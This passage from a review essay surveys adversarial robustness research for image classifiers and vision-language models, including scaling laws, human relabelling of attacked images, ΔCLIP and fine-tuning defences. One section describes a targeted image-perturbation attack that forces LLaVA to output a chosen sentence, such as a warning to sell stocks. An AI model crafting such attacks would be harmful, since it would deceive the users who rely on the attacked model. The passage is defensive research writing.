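The main comparison includes no adversarially trained models, and it uses "robustness" to mean error consistency on altered pictures, not accuracy under attack. We therefore can't tell from it whether adversarially trained models make more human-like errors. But the best mixed models reached a shape bias close to 70%, about the same as the robust ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues tested, so adversarial training is not the only way to reach that level. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite a recent finding that removing fine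 detail from an ordinary classifier's input reproduces part of the apparent human likeness of generative models. A comparison of robust and standard models would need to include a standard model with its input filtered in this way, especially since a simple filter reproduced much of adversarial training's effect on corrupted photographs.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, turn the meaningful gradients of robust models into a score. For each picture, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and reduce it to a map of positive, negative and inactive regions. They then extract the edges of this map and of the picture itself. One of their measures of the match is

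overlap = 2 × edge pixels in both / (edge pixels in the picture + edge pixels in the gradient map)

If the picture has 1,000 edge pixels, the gradient map has 600, and they share 400, the overlap score is (2 × 400) / (1,000 + 600), or 0.5. A higher score should indicate a more robust model.

Across 38 systems, from ordinary classifiers to models that answer questions about pictures, the score ranked 83.7% of pairs in the same order as attacks did. A random ranking would match about half. The score needed only ten unlabelled pictures and no attack. Agreement fell substantially when Wang and colleagues moved the gradient values to random positions, so the location of a model's sensitivity carries information about its robustness.

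However, the score does not use human judgements, and it treats the edges of a background meadow the same as the edges of a cow. It is also meant to match the ranking of models by robustness, which in the metamer experiments was a poor guide to which robust models were most like people.

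## Whether more data and larger models remove the cost

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and ImageNet about 1.2 million, which is little by current standards. The faults of robust models could therefore come from too little data and too small a network. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2018, in an exchange that Davis quotes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

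Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and hence more data, to correctly classify every small alteration of a picture than to classify most ordinary pictures. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Yudkowsky expected "weird squiggles", irregularities of the kind that adversarial examples expose, to remain in whatever a network learns by gradient descent. He thought a powerful enough search would keep finding them however much computing power anyone could realistically use.

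If Christiano is right, robust accuracy should keep rising with scale until classifiers err only on pictures in which the object has really changed. If Yudkowsky is right, robust accuracy should level off while classifiers still err on pictures in which people can see the original object, or stronger attacks should keep finding new failures. Neither of them specified a perturbation budget or an amount of computing, so an experiment can favour one side without settling the disagreement. They also didn't say whether scale would restore clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually reduces. That question needs separate evidence.

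The attacks by Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers as well as the model's, which Davis thought in 2024 was a clue in favour of Christiano's view. But these attacks show what a robust model's failures look like when the perturbation budget is large, and give little evidence of how fast the failures disappear as models grow.

### Why robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect Christiano's data requirement. In its model, a picture is a list of d numbers with the label +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite average pictures, and each example is its class average plus random noise. A simple classifier takes one example of class +1, multiplies a new picture by it entry by entry, adds up the products, and labels the picture +1 if the sum is positive.

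Suppose d = 10,000, each entry of the class average is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. For a new picture of class +1, the sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right after training on a single example. The classifier's weights have an average size of about 4.1, so an attacker who changes each entry by 0.25 can lower the sum by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200. The average sum is then close to zero, and accuracy falls to about a half.

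The weights are vulnerable because they consist mostly of noise from the one example. On an unaltered picture, the effects of this noise largely cancel, but an attacker can exploit every weight at once. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise and reduces the average size of a weight to about 1.5. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 3,800, and the classifier is almost always right again.

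In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. For a fixed ε, the extra factor is on the order of √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture. Real photographs do not follow this model, and the exact factor depends on constants, but the requirement grows with the size of the picture.

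In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, clean and robust accuracy conflict because the strong feature is sometimes wrong, and no amount of data helps. Enough data does remove the conflict in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, where a classifier can then do well both with and without an attack. The two proofs are compatible because they describe different data, and experiments are needed to determine which kind photographs resemble more closely.

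The data requirement also has exceptions. If every pixel in a picture is exactly −1 or 1, rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough again. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer reduced the number of training digits a robust network needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The experiments on photographs fit the main result. On CIFAR-10, a robust network correctly classified every training picture under attack, but only 47% of test pictures. Without attacks, its test accuracy was about 87%. The network had enough capacity to resist attacks on its training pictures, but this resistance did not fully carry over to new ones. On more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy without attacks stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did as training data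 was added.

Some of the extra pictures can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's error under attack into ordinary error and instability, meaning answers that change when an attack alters the picture. Instability can be measured without labels, and training on unlabelled pictures improved robust accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10.

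More data may not close the gap between robust and standard models in accuracy on unaltered inputs, though. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that extra training data can widen this gap, and finds that such data can either help or hurt a robust model's accuracy on those inputs.

### How far robust accuracy rises with scale

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Their networks had between 6 and 316 million parameters. Since 50,000 photographs are far too few for this purpose, they used image generators to make up to 100 million new ones. One of their formulas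 is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones.

The formula puts the floor, E, at 0.48 with an ideal generator and 0.56 with one of the best generators available. A second formula gives 0.52 and 0.55. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the ideal-generator floor into a robust accuracy of about 90%, measured with PGD, so their laws predict that scaling up would never bring a model to 100%.

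Under these laws, a hundredfold increase in computing should go into a network about 9 times as large and a dataset about 11 times as large. The previous record holder's network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, beat it by about one percentage point under AutoAttack. The shortage of data that Schmidt and colleagues described evidently remained.

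The best new model, trained on 500 million pictures, reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record. Its clean accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' robust model seven years earlier, and only 1.5 points below their standard network. But the best standard models now classify nearly all CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so a gap in clean accuracy of about 6 points remains, even with ten thousand times as many pictures as the original training set.

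Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness by scaling up would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best model took a little over 10^21. The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, one small dataset and one kind of attack. Better training methods or network designs could change how much robustness improves with added computation, and the researchers recommend working on those instead of simply scaling up.

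Both sides of the 2018 dispute can find support here. Christiano's prediction set no limit on computing, and robust accuracy keeps rising. Yudkowsky spoke of bounded amounts of computing, and 10^30 operations for a classifier that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes is beyond any realistic bound.

### Pictures that no longer show their labelled object

The predicted ceiling of 90% could mean that networks will always keep some squiggles, or that about a tenth of the attacked pictures deserve a new label. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and marked each answer as confident or not. The three team members later classified the unaltered versions too.

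The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one did so with confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some had become too unclear to recognise. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, such as a deer where there had been a horse.

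Tramèr and colleagues had shown that permitted changes can alter the correct label of a digit, but they had no comparable test for photographs at 8/255, the budget most researchers use. Here, changes within that budget altered the correct label of at least 7% of CIFAR-10's test pictures. Early results suggest that the attacks used in training also produce such pictures. If so, the network learns some wrong labels.

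The human results also come close to the predicted ceiling. If people would have recognised all 7,371 attacked pictures that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%. This agreement is suggestive, but it may partly be luck. The raters were a few members of the team, and nobody checked those 7,371 pictures. The attack may have changed what some of them appear to show, even though the network still gave the old label. People were also wrong about more than a tenth of the other 2,629 pictures before any attack, so the attack did not cause all their errors.

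Most of the network's failures are still real errors. Of the 2,629 pictures it got wrong, 1,902 were valid, meaning that the original object was still recognisable. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. Wrong labels make robust models look worse than they are, but they explain only a small part of the gap between the network and people.

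### Adversarial training from the start on web data

Models that learn from captions instead of class labels can train on much larger collections of pictures. OpenAI's CLIP, the best known, consists of two networks, one that turns pictures into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training makes the list for each picture more similar to the list for its own caption and less similar to those for other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the most similar. It can therefore handle classes it was not specifically trained on.

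Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, built attacks into this process from the beginning. For each picture, the model turns its similarity s to every caption in the batch into a probability:

probability of a caption = exp(s / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all captions

The constant τ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between captions. With τ = 0.05 and two captions, if a picture's similarity is 0.30 to the right caption and 0.20 to the wrong one, the right caption gets a probability of 88%. An attack that shifts the similarities to 0.22 and 0.26 lowers that probability to 31%. Wang and colleagues' model, ΔCLIP, learns to match attacked pictures with their original captions.

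Training began with small images and weak attacks to reduce computation. The model was trained on about 5.1 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two attack steps, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. Even so, training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors.

The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP L/14-336, which uses the same input image size. CLIP scored 0% on every dataset under the attack, which has an L∞ budget of 4/255.

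| Test pictures | CLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9% | 66.7% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 77.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 71.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 89.1% | 91.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 68.3% | 57.4% |

On ImageNet, the model loses only 1.8 points of clean accuracy. Although it had no specific training on ImageNet's classes, its accuracy under attack is only slightly below the 62.1% achieved by the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey.

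The other rows repeat the pattern of smaller robust models, with ΔCLIP doing better on sketches and renditions and worse on ObjectNet and especially ImageNet-A. This comparison cannot show whether adversarial training makes a network better at recognising an object's form and worse at finding it in an unusual scene, because ΔCLIP also has a larger network, learned from a different collection of web pictures, and used computer-written captions for half of its training.

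The same paper also reports results for OpenCLIP-L/14, which learned without attacks from 400 million publicly available pictures. It scored 59.9% on ObjectNet and 46.5% on ImageNet-A, where ΔCLIP's score was practically the same. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to give good results on ImageNet-A, so the change in data, rather than the adversarial training, could explain much of the 31-point loss there. OpenCLIP scored 59.6% on sketches, so switching to public web data doesn't by itself produce ΔCLIP's gain on them, though the larger network or the better captions might.

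For the same reason, the small loss on ImageNet may understate how much accuracy adversarial training takes away. The proper comparison would be a standard model with ΔCLIP's size, data and captions, which might well beat both models in the table. ΔCLIP does show that, with enough scale, a robust model can now be about as accurate on ordinary photographs as a widely used standard model, even if adversarial training still lowers its accuracy.

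The cost is more visible in other large robust encoders. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes two AdvXL encoders, which were introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). In one test, a multimodal model scored 75.5 on unaltered inputs with a standard CLIP encoder, compared with 65.8 and 67.5 with the AdvXL encoders. Under attacks of 4/255, it scored 28.4 with CLIP and about 51 with each AdvXL encoder.

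### Attacks that begin to write

Wang and colleagues also connected ΔCLIP to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures by passing an image encoder's output to a language model. They then trained the combination, called Δ²LLaVA, on pictures altered to make it predict the wrong next word. It resists strong attacks better than a LLaVA that only uses ΔCLIP. With an attack budget of 8/255, it scored 52.4% on a set of questions about pictures, compared with 41.1%, although it scored 5 points lower on unaltered pictures. The same training made the model collapse when it used an ordinary CLIP encoder, so the second stage of training seems to depend on the first.

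One test used an attack designed to make the model output an exact sentence, such as a warning to sell one's stocks. With image perturbations limited to 4/255, the attack always succeeded on the standard LLaVA and never on the robust versions. At 16/255, it succeeded on the most robust Δ²LLaVA in only 2 of 60 attempts.

In the attacked pictures for Δ²LLaVA at 16/255, parts of the target sentence seemed to appear as visible writing. The attack only adjusted pixels to make the sentence a more likely output, with no instruction to use letters. A plausible reason is that the training had made most invisible changes ineffective, so the easiest remaining method was to exploit the model's ability to read.

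This resembles the experiment in which attacks on a robust classifier added features of another animal to the picture. The failure has moved to where people can see it, which helps anyone who has to inspect pictures or understand errors. But the model still has a weakness that people don't share, since a person who noticed faint writing about the stock market on a photograph of a street would still describe the street. This observation comes from a few printed examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on pictures with misleading text might help, but they didn't test this.

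### Adding robustness to a finished model

Most researchers lack the resources to train a model like ΔCLIP from scratch, so several methods fine-tune the image encoder of an already trained CLIP model instead. TeCoA attacks ImageNet images and trains the encoder to match them with their class names. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same list of numbers as the original image.

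TeCoA and FARE can both weaken abilities CLIP already had. In Wang and colleagues' tests, with a training budget of 4/255, a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 74.9% after TeCoA and 70.8% after FARE. Its accuracy fell much further on ImageNet-A, from 70.8% to 19.8% and 23.7% respectively, and on ObjectNet, from 68.9% to 39.6% and 43.9%. All three models began with the same network and web data, so this is cleaner evidence of harm than the comparison with ΔCLIP. However, fine-tuning on ImageNet without attacks can also make CLIP less general, so the attacks may be responsible for only part of the loss.

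Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, suspected that the choice of pictures and the training aim were to blame. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains on a million captioned web pictures and keeps CLIP's original aim of matching each picture with its caption. A fuller version adds penalties that keep the encoder's output for attacked pictures close to its output for clean ones and to the original CLIP's output. The table shows average accuracy on 14 image collections for a small CLIP model, with a budget of 1/255 for both training and attack.

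| Fine-tuning of CLIP | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP is more accurate than TeCoA on both clean and attacked images, despite training on slightly fewer images. Some of the accuracy usually lost to adversarial training therefore comes from narrow training data and an objective that doesn't match pretraining. Adding more web images steadily improved AdvFLYP further. FARE keeps the most accuracy on clean images but is much easier to attack.

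The penalised AdvFLYP still loses more accuracy on difficult photographs than on drawings. Compared with the original CLIP, it fell from 29.7% to 13.3% on ImageNet-A and from 33.3% to 22.4% on ObjectNet, but only from 65.1% to 60.4% on renditions and from 39.5% to 37.1% on sketches. The network's size didn't change, so size can't explain the pattern here. This makes ΔCLIP's similar losses seem slightly less likely to be an accident of its data, although AdvFLYP also lacks a control trained on the same web pictures without attacks.

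The protection also holds only against small perturbations. When the budget was 4/255 instead of 1/255, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to about 4%. Apparent protection can also vanish under a better search. Another fine-tuning method, TGA-ZSR, averaged 37.9% accuracy under PGD in Xing and colleagues' tests but 0.07% under AutoAttack, so Yudkowsky's point about powerful searches applies to it.

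### Scale without adversarial training

Larger models and datasets might also provide some of the benefits credited to adversarial training, without training on adversarial examples. One commenter under Davis's post objected that excessive reliance on fine detail disappears at scale. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters cited in the thread, has a shape bias of 87%, closer to people's 96% than to the roughly 70% of Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50.

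Wei Dai asked whether scale had caused the rise in shape bias or merely coincided with it, since researchers who build large models also change the design and training, sometimes with such benchmarks in mind. The commenter replied that people had predicted the rise long before anyone could test it. A single model can't settle the question. The commenter also conceded that adversarial examples for such models still exist, and expected only that they would look less strange to people.

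Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures with geometric masks, pasted objects, noise, blur and artistic styles, and measured how many correct answers became wrong. Across all the models, the average failure rate in per cent followed

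failure rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula gives about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, a modest drop for 18,000 times as much data. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the same increase in data. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these simple fits do not separate the two effects.

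The quality of the data seemed to matter more than its quantity. The largest DINOv2 model, which learned without labels from a carefully selected collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the size of their datasets, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect noisy web data is the cause.

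They also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on pictures covered with masks. The networks then handled new mask shapes but not new colours, the kind of narrow improvement the second view predicts. People were more than 93% accurate even under the heaviest masks, although only six took part.

None of these alterations involved a search for the worst small change to a particular model's input, so the study mostly measures resistance to visible disturbances. Scale alone has done very little to protect models against attacks that do search for such changes. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and handles ImageNet's most difficult photographs far better than the robust models above, yet an attacker with a budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero on all 15 datasets that Wang and colleagues tried. Christiano's prediction was about adversarial training with enough capacity and data, and so far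 capacity and data have not made up for leaving out the adversarial training.
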